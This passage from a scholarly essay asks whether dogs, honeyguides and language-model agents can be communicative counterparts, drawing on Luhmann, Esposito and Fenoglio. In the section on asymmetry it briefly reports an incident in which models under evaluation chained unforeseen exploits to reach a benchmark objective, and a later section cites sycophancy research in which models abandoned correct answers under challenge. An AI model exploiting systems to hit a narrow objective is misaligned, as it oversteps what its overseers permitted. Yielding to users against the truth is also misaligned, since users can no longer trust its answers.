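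Critics reply that owners love their dogs, want to be understood, and so supply the dog's half of the conversation themselves. Sanders and Goode wrote about their own animals, so neither was a disinterested observer. Knowing a dog for a long time doesn't guarantee that an owner will read it correctly, either. *Exploring Dog Agency* (Verstraete, 2026) cites several studies in which owners often failed to recognise their dogs' emotional state, and others in which they read their dogs' body language well.

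Mohammed adopts the sociologists' answer, "critical anthropomorphism". Researchers cannot avoid drawing on human experience when they observe and describe an animal, so they should use it to form ideas about what the animal is doing and then test those ideas against its behaviour and biology. The primatologist Frans de Waal adds that refusing to see real similarities between humans and other animals, which he calls "anthropodenial", is also a mistake.

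This answer is right about method, but it does not show that any particular owner has read her dog correctly. Showing that requires that her reading could turn out to be wrong. The farmer who prays for rain can treat any weather as a reply, so he never discovers that he has misunderstood. By contrast, some of the 21 owners Verstraete interviewed admitted that their dog sometimes wanted to tell them something and they had no idea what. One described a dog that puts a paw on his owner's arm while she is typing, or sits beside her, and waits until she acknowledges him. If she offers him a toy and he keeps waiting, she has some reason to doubt her reading.

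Colin Jerolmack proposes a compromise that places interactions on a continuum from less to more shared understanding, since nobody can be certain that a person and an animal understand a game in the same way. This fits the differences between an owner's exchanges with Rex and her exchanges with a friend. But it also fits the behaviour of many wild animals in close contact with people, and it does not treat domestication as a dividing line.

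### Dogs that press buttons

When owners speak for their pets, one remedy is to give the pets words to use themselves. In 2018 Christina Hunger began teaching her dog Stella to use a soundboard, a set of buttons that each play a recorded word when pressed. Thousands of owners have since tried it. Typically, the owner repeatedly presses "outside" and then opens the door. When the dog eventually presses the button, by accident or on purpose, the owner opens the door.

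Federico Rossano's group at the University of California, San Diego, first tested whether dogs knew what the buttons were for. For *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* (Bastos, Evenson and colleagues, 2024), researchers visited 30 dogs at home. One researcher covered the buttons with coloured stickers and hid in another room, so the colleague who pressed them did not know which button played which word. The colleague and the owner listened to music on headphones, and the owner also wore a sleep mask. After pressing a button, the colleague looked towards the dog and stood still for a minute. The people who scored the videos could not see any humans and did not know which button the colleague had pressed.

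In a second experiment, the owners of 29 other dogs either spoke the words or pressed the buttons themselves while wearing mirrored sunglasses. Across both experiments, after a word for play, the odds that a dog's act was directed at toys were about seven times the average. After "out" or "outside", the odds of an act directed at the door rose by about the same factor. Words for food had no clear effect, perhaps because the tests took place between meals. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 56 times for play words.

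Dogs responded similarly to owners and strangers, and to speech and buttons. The owners knew which word they were using, so the first experiment is better evidence against cueing. Other results suggest that buttons are a poor way to talk to a dog. In *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words*, dogs that knew spoken commands obeyed them most reliably when a person spoke them live, less reliably when a loudspeaker played them, and least reliably when a button device did. The soundboard dogs may have done better because they had heard the same few recordings many times.

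These experiments show that the dogs had associated some words with what usually follows. Some evidence suggests that hearing such a word also makes a dog expect what follows. Science News' *Dogs know words for their favorite toys* describes an experiment in which dogs heard their owner name a toy and then hold one up. Electrodes on the dogs' heads picked up a larger signal when the toy did not match the name. Baecker's account of a participant includes expectations that can be disappointed, so this result gives some support for counting dogs as participants, although in all these tests the dogs only reacted to a person speaking.

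In *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*, Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024) studied the dogs' own messages using records that owners had entered in an app over 21 months. The records covered 152 dogs and included 194,901 uses of the soundboard by the dogs and 65,682 by the owners. About 29% of the dogs' uses involved more than one button.

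The researchers tested three ways the presses could be meaningless. A dog that copied its owner would favour the buttons its owner pressed most, but the link between dogs' and owners' presses was very weak. A dog that pressed anything for a reward would produce random pairs of presses, but most dogs' pairs were less random than those in simulations of the same soundboards. A dog that trod on buttons by accident would produce pairs that depended on the layout, but some pairs were common across households even though their layouts differed. Words for food and play, for example, occurred together about one and a half times as often as expected from how often each was pressed.

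This is good evidence that many of the dogs pressed buttons on purpose, but weaker evidence that they combined meanings. The analysis ignored the order of the presses and cut longer sequences into pairs. A dog that presses "food" and then "play" may be asking for both, or may be trying one previously rewarded button after another. Bastos and colleagues think it unlikely that owners in so many homes rewarded the same pairs, but owners may well find the same things charming or urgent. Owners also decided which presses to record. The researchers acknowledge that owners may have logged interesting presses more readily than dull ones, and are now collecting continuous video from some homes. The affiliations on the two papers include FluentPet, which sells such buttons, and the related company CleverPet.

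A 2026 summary of the group's work, UC San Diego's *Can Dogs Talk?*, claims that dogs can respond appropriately to specific words and that some use consistent two-word combinations, but not that they have human language. Videos on social media make much stronger claims. *Talking Dogs*, a critical study of the phenomenon, describes one in which a dog presses "pool" and "mad", and her trainer says that the pool is broken and the dog is angry about it. But the dog moves slowly and stands calmly, and without the trainer's commentary a viewer would not connect the two words. The trainer also guides the dog towards the board with a hand and a leg.

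That scene contains two separate problems. A dog is *cued* when its trainer's movements lead it to a button. The horse Clever Hans, in Berlin in the early 1900s, was also cued. He appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was watching his questioners, who unwittingly relaxed when he reached the right number. A trainer *over-interprets* when she builds a story about a broken pool from two button presses.

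Cueing weakens the claim that dogs are counterparts much less than over-interpretation does. Hans could not add, but he was extraordinarily responsive to the person in front of him. A cued dog likewise responds to its owner, even if the word on the button originated with her. With over-interpretation, the dog contributes nothing to the meaning, because the owner would have found one in any two buttons.

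Repair offers a way to tell the difference. If a dog presses "outside" and the owner, on a researcher's instructions, brings a ball, a dog that wanted to go out should ignore the ball and press again or go to the door, while a dog that was pressing for any reward should be happy to play. One of Verstraete's interviewees reports that when the food buttons beside the piano stopped working, her dog pressed the piano keys with its nose to get attention. A single anecdote from an owner proves little, but it describes the right sort of behaviour, because the dog tried another way of asking when the first failed.

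Rex can do most of this without a soundboard. If he barks at the door and his owner brings food, he can answer her by leaving the food and barking again. Buttons make his signals more specific and easier to record.

### Shared history and the honeyguides

A long common history might explain how dogs and people came to have such exchanges. Estimates of when people began domesticating wolves range from about 10,000 to 30,000 years ago. No dog remembers that history, so it can affect Rex only through what he inherited and what people have learned to do with dogs, such as whistling, throwing sticks and saying "walk" in a certain tone.

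Time spent together does not produce such customs by itself. Rats have lived beside people for thousands of years, eating their grain and adapting to their houses. But people and wild rats have developed almost no signals for each other, so the lawyer at Autun had to represent the rats without any input from them.

The greater honeyguide, a bird that nobody breeds or keeps, is a more serious problem for Teubner's restriction. It eats beeswax but has difficulty getting into bees' nests. When it knows of a nest, it may approach a person, chatter, and fly from tree to tree while the person follows. The honey-hunter subdues the bees with smoke, opens the nest and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind.

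The hunters also call the birds. Yao honey-hunters in the Niassa reserve in northern Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg published an experiment testing whether the birds understood this call as more than a sign that people were nearby. They went on 72 15-minute walks with hunters while a loudspeaker played the honey-hunting call, other human sounds or the song of a dove. A honeyguide led them on about 66% of walks with the call, compared with about 33% with the other sounds. The chance of being shown a bees' nest rose from about 17% to 54%.

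The birds seem to take the traditional call as a sign that the person wants honey and will follow. The comparison with other human sounds is the most important evidence for this, because if the birds only used voices to locate people, any words would have worked.

The same measure of dependence that gave 0.53 bits for Rex gives only about 0.08 bits here, assuming that hunters used the call on half their walks. The comparison needs care because Rex's figures were invented and the birds' are real. A hunter cannot know whether a honeyguide is within earshot, and a bird that never heard the call counts as one that failed to respond. Still, the low figure accurately reflects the hunter's situation, because his calls often get no answer.

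In 2023 Spottiswoode and Brian Wood tested whether honeyguides respond more to the call used by local people. The Hadza of northern Tanzania call the birds with a melodious whistle, while the Yao of Mozambique use a trill and grunt. The researchers played both calls in both places. Birds in Tanzania were more than three times as likely to cooperate when they heard the Hadza whistle as when they heard the Yao call. Birds in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle. How well the sounds carried did not explain the difference.

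Spottiswoode and Wood infer that honeyguides learn the calls of the people around them. The young cannot learn these calls from their parents, because females lay their eggs in other birds' nests. The experiment does not rule out that each population inherits a preference for its local call, but learning more naturally explains such a close match with human custom.

Honeyguides therefore meet the reconstructed standard of proto-meaning. They select what to do based on more than the immediate sound, and they share a medium with people. Their guiding also depends on what the follower does, because a bird cannot lead someone who stays put. Both sides can start the exchange, and each can tell the other something it does not know, so in this respect honeyguides are better informants than most pets.

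The honeyguide has a much smaller repertoire than Rex, however, and it and the hunter communicate about only one topic. The hunter also addresses any honeyguide that hears him. He usually has no name for the bird to which he could attach a history, so it is usually not a person in Luhmann's sense. One can therefore be a counterpart in an exchange without becoming an individual address. This does not support Teubner's limit, which concerns successful interaction.

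If "domesticated" covered any species whose behaviour has been influenced over generations by dealings with people, it might include honeyguides, even though people don't cage or breed them. But the word would then no longer refer specifically to farm animals and pets, and it would still exclude apes with no such history. *Animals as Communication Partners* (2026), a review of research on several species, recounts how the bonobo Kanzi learned to use graphic symbols by watching people use them. The review also reports that he put the soap in the refrigerator when asked. Living with people was enough for Kanzi to learn to communicate with them, even though his ancestors had not lived with people.

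The review also treats apes, elephants and marine mammals as communicative partners because of their emotions and empathy. Those traits are not enough here. Bonobos console one another by touching and hugging, but that does not by itself make a wild bonobo a partner in an exchange with people.

### Domesticated animals that nobody addresses

People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. A typical broiler, a chicken bred to grow quickly for meat, lives for about six weeks in a shed with tens of thousands of others. Machines deliver its food and water, and the farmer walks through mainly to check the birds and remove the dead. He doesn't name the birds and has no reason to wonder what any one of them expects of him.

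The broiler is as fully domesticated as Rex, and people have kept chickens for thousands of years, so it also has a long shared history with humans. But it has no exchanges with people in which they could take its behaviour as an answer. The farmer adjusts the ventilation when the birds pant and crowd together, but he responds to them as the engineers respond to the river's level.

| Animal | Domesticated? | Shared signals with people? | Dealings with particular people? | Counterpart? |
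|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-raised wolf | No | Some, through learning | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Kanzi | No | Yes, through learning | Yes | Yes |
| Wild honeyguide | No | Yes, by local custom | Not required | Yes, when seeking honey |
| Wild rat | No | Almost none | Rarely | No |
| Broiler chicken | Yes | Few | Almost none | Not as farmers usually keep it |

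Using domestication as the test thus wrongly excludes honeyguides, Kanzi and some wolves, and wrongly includes the animals that make up most of the domesticated population. Shared signals predict the final column better. In most of these cases, the signals develop through interactions between particular individuals, though a local custom can take the place of those interactions, as it does with honeyguides.

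Domestication remains a useful rough sign that an animal can communicate with people, because it often produces the conditions for doing so. It makes animals less afraid of people, so they stay close enough to learn. In dogs, it also seems to make the skill appear in the first weeks of life, and exposure to people may account for much of its later development. ETV Bharat's *Dogs May Be Listening More Closely Than We Thought* (2026) reports on a Hungarian experiment that compared the brain activity of 20 companion dogs and 20 people as they listened to streams of syllables. The dogs' brains picked out word-like patterns using a strategy that researchers had previously observed only in humans. The researchers had reasoned that if dogs showed such tuning, it could come from simple learning after years of hearing people talk.

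Domestication cannot be the criterion for being a counterpart, because it is fixed at birth and an animal can become a counterpart later. Suppose a worker takes a broiler hen home from the shed. Within a few weeks she may come when he calls, peck at the back door when her dish is empty, and walk away when he picks up the carrier he once used to take her to the vet. Her genes and her species' history have not changed.

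## Adaptable software agents as counterparts

A hen can become a counterpart because her dealings with a person change what she does. "Adaptable", Teubner's word for software, refers to the same kind of change, which makes it a more promising criterion than "domesticated". He doesn't define it, but his discussion of electronic contracts shows that he meant contracting programs that learn from experience and so can change their own instructions. He wrote about them partly in the future tense, as something the law would soon have to deal with.

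A tram ticket machine does none of this. A scripted chatbot comes closer. Suppose a telephone company's chatbot asks a customer whether she is writing about a bill or a fault. She replies that she is moving house, and it repeats the question. Its author could add a branch for moving house, and a script with a thousand branches would seldom get stuck, but her objection would still change nothing that the author had not foreseen. By contrast, if an adaptable purchasing agent found that paper sellers lower their prices at the end of the month, it might start to bid later. The next seller would then face a different bidder, although nobody had rewritten the code.

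The obvious candidates today are agents based on large language models. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and let it carry out a task in many steps. Such an agent fits the 2007 description less neatly than the paper buyer does, because the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same while people are using it.

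### Luhmann on computers

Luhmann died in 1998, long before anyone could chat with such a model. His claim that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning comes from *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997).

This objection must rest on more than computers' lack of minds, because Luhmann thought that social systems form meaning without being minds. He also thought that having a mind would not be enough. According to Baecker, Luhmann remarked that even conscious computers need not worry us unless they can take part in communication. To do that, they would have to deal with ignorance as well as knowledge, which he considered unlikely.

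In the same book, however, he calls it an open question whether working or playing with computers is communication, and whether double contingency is present on both sides. Esposito quotes this passage in *Artificial Communication?* (2017), and her own work starts from these questions.

### Esposito's partner that does not think

For Luhmann, even a mistaken understanding completes a communication. Someone who waves away a fly has therefore communicated with a neighbour who takes the wave as a greeting and waves back. The person waving was still thinking about something, but Esposito asks what happens when the other party is a software agent that does not think at all and the user knows it.

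She argues that an algorithm can be a partner only if its output is contingent for the user, meaning that it could have been different and that it answers what that particular user has asked. A watch does not meet this condition. It gives information, but nobody gets angry with it for being late or wonders what it means by showing ten past four. All working watches show the same time, and if one becomes unpredictable, its owner concludes that it is broken. Most importantly, the owner does not decide what to do based on what the watch might do.

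Esposito's precedent is Luhmann's box of index cards, which he filled over several decades and connected by an elaborate system of references. In a partly joking 1981 article, he described the box as a partner in communication. A query led him along the references to combinations of cards that he had never planned, so the answer did not exist until he asked. If he had only retrieved a forgotten note, he would have been consulting his own past thoughts. Esposito adds that the box was a partner only for Luhmann, and that other people who consult it communicate with him through it.

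In such cases users face what she calls virtual contingency, which is their own contingency reworked so that it looks like somebody else's. She thinks self-learning algorithms go further, because they draw on what millions of people contribute to the web and develop a contingency of their own. Her example is AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In 2017 she still left open whether this was communication or needed a different concept.

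Esposito later called this "artificial communication". In *Artificial Communication* (2022), she argues that if machines contribute to social intelligence, it is because people have learned to communicate with them, not because the machines think as people do. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, she applies the idea to ChatGPT, whose output people use to create information that is relevant to them. *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* uses her phrase "controlled lack of control" to describe the result, in which replies vary enough to be interesting but training and design keep them relevant.

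Esposito states her position most clearly in *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), where she writes that people communicate *through* Google Search but *with* a language model. The search engine links to texts that people wrote, while the language model often gives an answer that no human being had ever formulated. She adds that the model is still not an alter ego, because it has access to the world only through its data and any empathy it shows is simulated.

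The helpful distinction between search results and a chatbot's reply rests on whether somebody else has already said what the user reads, not on contingency. Search results also depend on the query and can surprise the user as much as a chatbot's reply. The same program can produce both kinds of output. When a user asks a model to recite a poem, she is reading the poet's words. If she asks why the third line sounds clumsy and then disputes the explanation, there may be no person behind the reply for her to communicate with.

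### The argument from asymmetry

Esposito explains how a program's output can enter communication, but not why people treat some outputs as correct or justified and others as mistakes. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) tries to fill this gap by combining the ideas of Luhmann and Esposito with those of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from their use in shared practices, or "language games", in which people can correct one another.

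He also relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. A seller who says the paper will arrive on Friday has made a commitment, and the customer can ask him what went wrong if it hasn't come by Monday.

In Fenoglio's view, a language model's outputs circulate as Luhmann describes. People read them, reply to them and act on them. But the model commits itself to nothing and keeps no score. He defines the resulting asymmetry by three conditions:

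- people alone enforce what counts as correct
- people alone are accountable
- an output has practical standing only if people take it up

He holds that these conditions are structural, so a more capable model only makes them easier to forget.

The uptake condition applies equally to machines and people. On Luhmann's account, a letter that nobody reads is not communication, whoever wrote it.

The condition about correctness is less secure than it looks. If a coding agent tells a programmer that she has confused two date formats, and she checks and finds that she has, the agent has applied a standard to her work. Fenoglio can reply that the objection has standing only because she accepted it, but the same would be true of a colleague's objection if nobody else was involved. He can also say that the standard comes from human practices, but an apprentice gets her standards from those practices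 too, although she, unlike the agent, may have to answer for applying them badly.

The argument therefore rests mainly on accountability, and Fenoglio describes present practice correctly. If the purchasing agent orders 40,000 cases of paper instead of 40, the seller bills the firm. But Rex's owner likewise pays if he bites the postman, and Rex can still correct her when she misunderstands his bark. If a communicative counterpart had to be accountable, Teubner's list would lose its animals as well as its software.

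Fenoglio's claim that greater capability could never matter follows from his choice of test. The test, which he calls positional, treats undertaking a commitment as having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction whoever undertakes it. No behaviour could therefore prove that a system has undertaken one, and he says he designed the test this way. But on this view people don't get their standing by ability alone either, since others have to grant it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could grant it to artificial systems. If they could, the asymmetry is a feature of current institutions, not of every possible exchange between a person and a machine.

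Fenoglio's departure from Luhmann matters most when programs write to one another. He holds that an exchange between programs does not count as communication if no human ever reads it or acts on it. He applies this even to an experiment in which interacting language models developed their own conventions. In his view, these conventions are stable patterns that count as norms only if people take them up at some point.

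Fenoglio is more convincing about responsibility. He discusses a security incident that OpenAI described in July 2026, in which models under evaluation chained unforeseen exploits to reach a narrow benchmark objective. He calls this unsupervised execution, because people had set the objective and permissions and had to answer for the result. But who must answer for an exchange is a different question from whether one took place. If two purchasing agents haggle overnight, whether each bid depends on the other side's last offer is already settled before anyone reads the log.

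### Three ways of adapting

A language model can adapt within a conversation although its parameters do not change, because it takes the conversation so far as input for each new reply. If a customer asks for prices without tax, the model can leave tax out of its later replies. It may retain none of this after the conversation, in which case it is in the same position as the man with amnesia.

Many products add a stored memory by saving notes about a user or searching earlier conversations, then inserting what they find into the model's input. A user who mentioned a nut allergy in March may therefore get a recipe without almonds in June. Agents on long tasks also write notes to files and read them later. An agent that writes "check the delivery address before ordering" and later follows the note has changed its own instructions almost literally as Teubner described, although its parameters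 stay the same.

Retraining does change the parameters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and engineers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters preferred. Fenoglio describes this as feeding selected human judgements back into the program as a training signal. Retraining changes how the model behaves towards everybody, including people who never complained, and the company decides when to do it. This makes it more like breeding than like learning from a particular person. A retrained model comes with a disposition to respond to people, much as a puppy does.

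A software agent only needs to adapt within a conversation to be a counterpart, though stored memory adds a shared history like the one Rex has with his owner. A model that changed only through retraining would be a poor partner, because a user's objections would not affect its replies in that conversation and could at best improve later replies to other people.

### Ignorance, clarification and repair

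Being able to adapt in a conversation does not mean doing it well. Luhmann's condition about ignorance is a good place to begin, because a participant who does not know something can say so or ask.

Language models can decline to answer, so Esposito goes too far in attributing their "hallucinations", or confident false statements, to a need to always respond, even when their data are insufficient or the request is ambiguous. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while the share of correct answers barely differed, at 24% and 22%. OpenAI argues that training encourages guessing because most tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for admitting ignorance. Training can therefore also make models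 better at admitting ignorance, although a model that declines half the questions may still decline some it could answer correctly and answer others wrongly.

Asking is the more sociable response. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied "grounding", which is how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. They classified the moves in logs of conversations between people and between people and AI assistants. The language models initiated clarification about a third as often as people did, and made follow-up requests about a sixteenth as often. When grounding failed early in a conversation, trouble was more likely later.

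These figures give some empirical support to Fenoglio's asymmetry, since people did most of the checking. But they only measure how often each side checked, and that can change. A model that asks a useful question about an ambiguous request does some of the work that was supposed to be left to people.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) examined how language models perform when a request becomes clear only gradually. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so the splitting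 and rewording alone could not explain it.

The models' best results fell only moderately, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models often proposed a full solution too early, made assumptions about missing facts, and kept those assumptions when the facts arrived. A person who has misheard the beginning of a story may do the same, but she will usually notice at some point that the story no longer makes sense.

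The simulated user supplied further information but did not normally say "no, that's wrong", so the experiment does not directly measure how models respond to objections. It also dates from spring 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so the 39% should not be taken as the rate for an agent of late 2026. Coding agents now routinely run a program, read the error message and revise what they wrote. This is repair of a sort, but an error message shows that the code has failed, and a person may object to code that works perfectly but does the wrong thing.

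### Can a language model refuse or leave?

A model may also correct itself too readily. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged the answers of three leading models to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models gave way in 58% of cases. In 44% the change was from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 15% from a right answer to a wrong one. (The parts exceed the total slightly because of rounding.)

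The earlier calculation about Rex avoided this problem because his owner objected only when he had made a mistake. Users of language models also object to correct answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a user challenges half of a program's answers, that half of the challenges are justified, and that the program revises an answer only when challenged. An obliging program gives way to 90% of challenges, justified or not, while a discerning one gives way to 90% of the justified challenges and 10% of the others.

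| | Dependence of revision on being challenged | Dependence of revision on whether the challenge is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Obliging program | 0.76 bits | 0 bits |
| Discerning program | 0.31 bits | 0.53 bits |

The obliging program is much better at repair by the measure used for Rex. But the user can't learn from its agreement whether he was right. Error correction is therefore evidence of a counterpart only if the other party can also stand by what it said.

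Baecker's condition of independence also requires that a participant be free to leave. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that two of its Claude language models could end chats in its consumer app (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*). They were to do so only when a user asked them to, or as a last resort when a user remained abusive or kept asking for harmful material after several attempts to redirect the conversation. They were not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk. Anthropic presented the measure as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 also mentions the ability, and extends it to Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

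This differs from the purchasing agent that breaks off at 40 euros because its firm has set that limit. Anthropic wrote the rule, but the model has to judge whether a particular conversation falls under it. An employee whose manager allows her to hang up on abusive callers has a real but limited freedom to leave. The model's freedom is much narrower. It is meant for extreme cases, so nearly every user deals with a partner that does not leave. A user whose chat has ended can also open a new one at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, and the same model will answer.

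Self-reference, another of Baecker's conditions, is also hard to settle. Fenoglio reviews experiments in which models could to some extent predict their own behaviour and recognise text they had written, although the recognition depended on how the researchers worded the prompt. In 2025 Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and found that the model's reports about itself sometimes, but unreliably, reflected the change. Fenoglio replies that even a true report about an internal state is not a commitment. But Baecker's condition requires only that a participant be able to distinguish itself from the exchange, and the evidence suggests that models do this in part.

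### What is the counterpart?

If the same model answers in the new chat, it is hard to say who left the old one, because "the software agent" could refer to at least four different things.

| Candidate | What it contributes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | General abilities and dispositions | It serves many users at once, and one conversation need not affect another |
| The running instance | The computation of a particular reply | It may last only seconds, and another computer can produce the next reply |
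| The persona | A name, a manner and a history that users expect to continue | It can keep its name when the model behind it changes |
| The company | Rules, retraining and legal responsibility | Nobody there normally reads or chooses the reply |

The question does not arise with Rex, because his name, body, memory and temperament go together. In software they can be separated, so we can find out which matters by changing one and keeping the others. If a different computer takes over mid-conversation, with the same model and the same text, the user notices nothing. So she is not talking to the running instance, understood as a particular stretch of computing.

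In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that many people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. The product's name and the company stayed the same, but many users complained that they had lost the partner they knew, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. To persist, a persona evidently needs more than a name; it also needs a fairly stable way of responding, which the model supplies.

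The model cannot be the whole answer either. If a seller persuades a purchasing agent to accept a later delivery, he has not persuaded the thousands of other agents that run on the same model. His argument changed only the text of that negotiation and perhaps a stored note. Esposito observes that users of Perplexity, a search service built on language models, can choose which model handles their question, as they might choose between asking a doctor and asking a friend. This choice explains how people select a partner, but not how they keep track of a particular exchange.

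Complaints about billing or harm rightly go to the company, but the company does not answer the seller's last offer unless every answer the model gives counts as the company's own, as a sales manager's signature counts as her employer's. The people who wrote the text from which the model learned to haggle are even further removed from the exchange, and none of them can respond to the seller's price.

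The counterpart is best understood as the persona in a particular conversation, together with any memory that carries over into the next one. The user addresses this persona, her words change it, and it can confirm or disappoint her expectations. It is a person in Luhmann's thin sense, and the model is the process that produces its replies. It is also more fragile than Rex, because deleting a file can remove its history without affecting its abilities. If a chat ends under Anthropic's rule, this persona has left the exchange, although the model is available again a moment later.

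### Criteria met, disputed and left to definition

| Criterion | Do language-model agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Selection by a non-trivial system in a medium shared with people | Yes |
| Replies that depend on the particular move | Yes |
| Adaptation within a conversation | Yes, though unevenly |
| Adaptation between conversations | Yes, where a memory carries over |
| Repair that distinguishes good objections from bad ones | Disputed, and different for different models |
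| Dealing with ignorance | Disputed; they can decline and ask, but in 2025 they seldom asked |
| Independence and self-reference | Disputed |
| Forming meaning or understanding | Depends on the definition |
| Accountability for what one says | Not at present; whether a counterpart needs it depends on the definition |

Researchers can test the disputed criteria by measuring, for example, how often an agent asks before it acts or whether it yields only to good objections. Their findings may be different next year.

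The remaining disagreements are about how to define communication. ZeMKI, a media research centre in Bremen, notes in its announcement of a working paper on conversational agents that many definitions presuppose two "morally autonomous selves", a phrase it takes from John Durham Peters. Anyone who starts from such a definition can accept every measurement in this field and still deny that a language model is a counterpart, while starting from Luhmann's three selections makes it equally easy to say that it is one.

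In *Virtual Contingency in the Web Communication*, Esposito argues that who or what operates as a partner can't be settled in advance, because it depends on the operations actually going on. If she means that criteria are useless, she goes too far, since without them a roulette wheel might qualify whenever a gambler spoke to it. But her argument is right about software in one important respect, because the same model can be a partner in one process and not in another. It may bargain with a seller, who takes its bids as answers and reconsiders his price, while in another process it converts a list of 10,000 addresses into a standard format. In the second job, nobody gives it anything but the list, and the firm that receives the addresses has no more of an exchange with it than a farmer has with a broiler chicken.

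## Whether standing depends on capacity or on treatment

A language model has the same abilities when it bargains with a seller as when it reformats addresses, but it is a counterpart only when it bargains. The difference is in how people deal with it, which seems to support the view that standing depends on treatment. Teubner often writes as if he held this view. In his account, society makes its actors by attributing acts to them, whatever their inner properties. But he limits successful interaction to non-humans to which a capacity for proto-meaning "can be ascribed". It is hard to see why a capacity should matter if attribution makes something an actor.

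### Attributions that last

Whether the phrase "can be ascribed" reconciles these claims depends on what "can" means. If it means only that people are able to make the ascription, the phrase sets no limit, because people have ascribed anger to storms and guilt to rats. If it means that the ascription must be true, standing depends on capacity, and attribution is only how people recognise that capacity. Teubner can hardly mean the second, since he says it does not matter if the other's communicative abilities are fictional.

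The best reading is probably that people may attribute acts to whatever they like, but only some of these attributions survive repeated exchange. A seller can keep haggling with a software purchasing agent because it makes counter-offers he can use, but he would soon give up haggling with his printer. Teubner's account of the "biography" of persons gives this reading some support. A person, in his sense, starts as a bare point to which people attribute acts, and becomes more fully defined as they learn from their dealings with it.

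However, a lasting attribution is evidence of a counterpart only if the other party's behaviour could have made it fail. The farmer's belief that his prayers are answered can survive any weather, so its survival proves little.

### Where societies draw the border

In 1970 the sociologist Thomas Luckmann argued that the border of the social world is not fixed and that it would be ethnocentric to assume only living humans can be social actors. According to *The Analysis of the Borders of the Social World* (Lindemann, 2005), Luckmann's evidence came from fieldwork by anthropologists, who had described societies in which plants, animals or the dead could also be social actors.

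The church court at Autun drew the border differently from a modern court when it tried the rats in 1522. The bishop's vicar summoned them to appear on a particular day, which presupposes that a rat can obey a summons or ignore it. The court then could not decide how long to give the rats to appear, and adjourned indefinitely. Other courts went further and punished animals. Teubner mentions a dog in Austria that spent a year in prison and a Russian he-goat banished to Siberia. According to Lindemann, some official documents even state that the animal confessed. A judge who accepted a dog's confession must have believed that the dog understood his questions.

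The rats of Autun had standing before the court, but they were not counterparts, because the trial could have gone the same way even if every rat in the diocese had died the week before.

Societies can also deny standing to those who can answer. Teubner notes that changes in social organisation have affected the standing of human beings too, such as slaves and women. Slaves answered their owners every day, yet the law treated them as property. Luckmann's evidence therefore shows that societies decide who has standing, but it doesn't show that they decide who can answer.

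Lindemann wants sociologists to study how people draw the border, without assuming where it lies. She thinks Luckmann made this difficult by starting from a philosophical account of consciousness that no fieldwork could correct. She also criticises Latour for assuming that the scientists and engineers in a laboratory are actors and letting them decide what else is an actor. She starts from a relationship in which each side expects the other to have expectations about it. She identifies a core group whose members demonstrably have such relationships, because they talk to one another, and then observes how they deal with doubtful cases.

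### Patients who may be answering

Between 1997 and 1999 Lindemann did this in intensive care and neurological rehabilitation, where the doubtful cases were human beings. In a unit for children and teenagers with severe brain damage, the staff tried to establish a "yes/no code" with patients who could not speak. A patient might close her eyes or raise an eyebrow for "yes", and nobody knew beforehand which movement it would be.

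The staff counted a movement as a reply if the patient used it consistently, made it within a few seconds of the question, and gave answers that made some sense. One therapist would ask a patient whether she liked the music and later whether she disliked it. If the patient made the same movement both times, it probably did not mean "yes".

Vera, who was 13, spent six months in the unit. At first the staff recorded that, when calm, she answered simple questions "almost adequately" by closing her eye. Her mother later judged about 80% of the code comprehensible. But by the final record the staff could not confirm that there was a code. A therapist had noticed that Vera also closed her eyes when nobody had asked her anything, slowly, as if in a delayed blink. The therapists had grown closer to Vera by then and had learned how she expressed pain and other feelings, and knowing her better made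 them less inclined to believe that the eye-closing was an answer.

Marcus, also 13, had brain damage from a lightning strike. The staff had already accepted that he answered questions. When he winced during a physical therapy session, the therapist asked whether the light was blinding him. She switched on a dimmer lamp and asked if that was better. He raised his eyebrows, which she took as a "yes". In another session, the music therapist offered him a choice between a CD with a story and playing an instrument. He blinked at both options, and again when she asked whether he wanted the CD. This is weaker evidence than the lamp exchange, because a patient who blinked at everything would have done the same. The music therapist admitted that she had sometimes imagined a "yes", but when she was wrong, Marcus usually tensed up or reacted in some other way.

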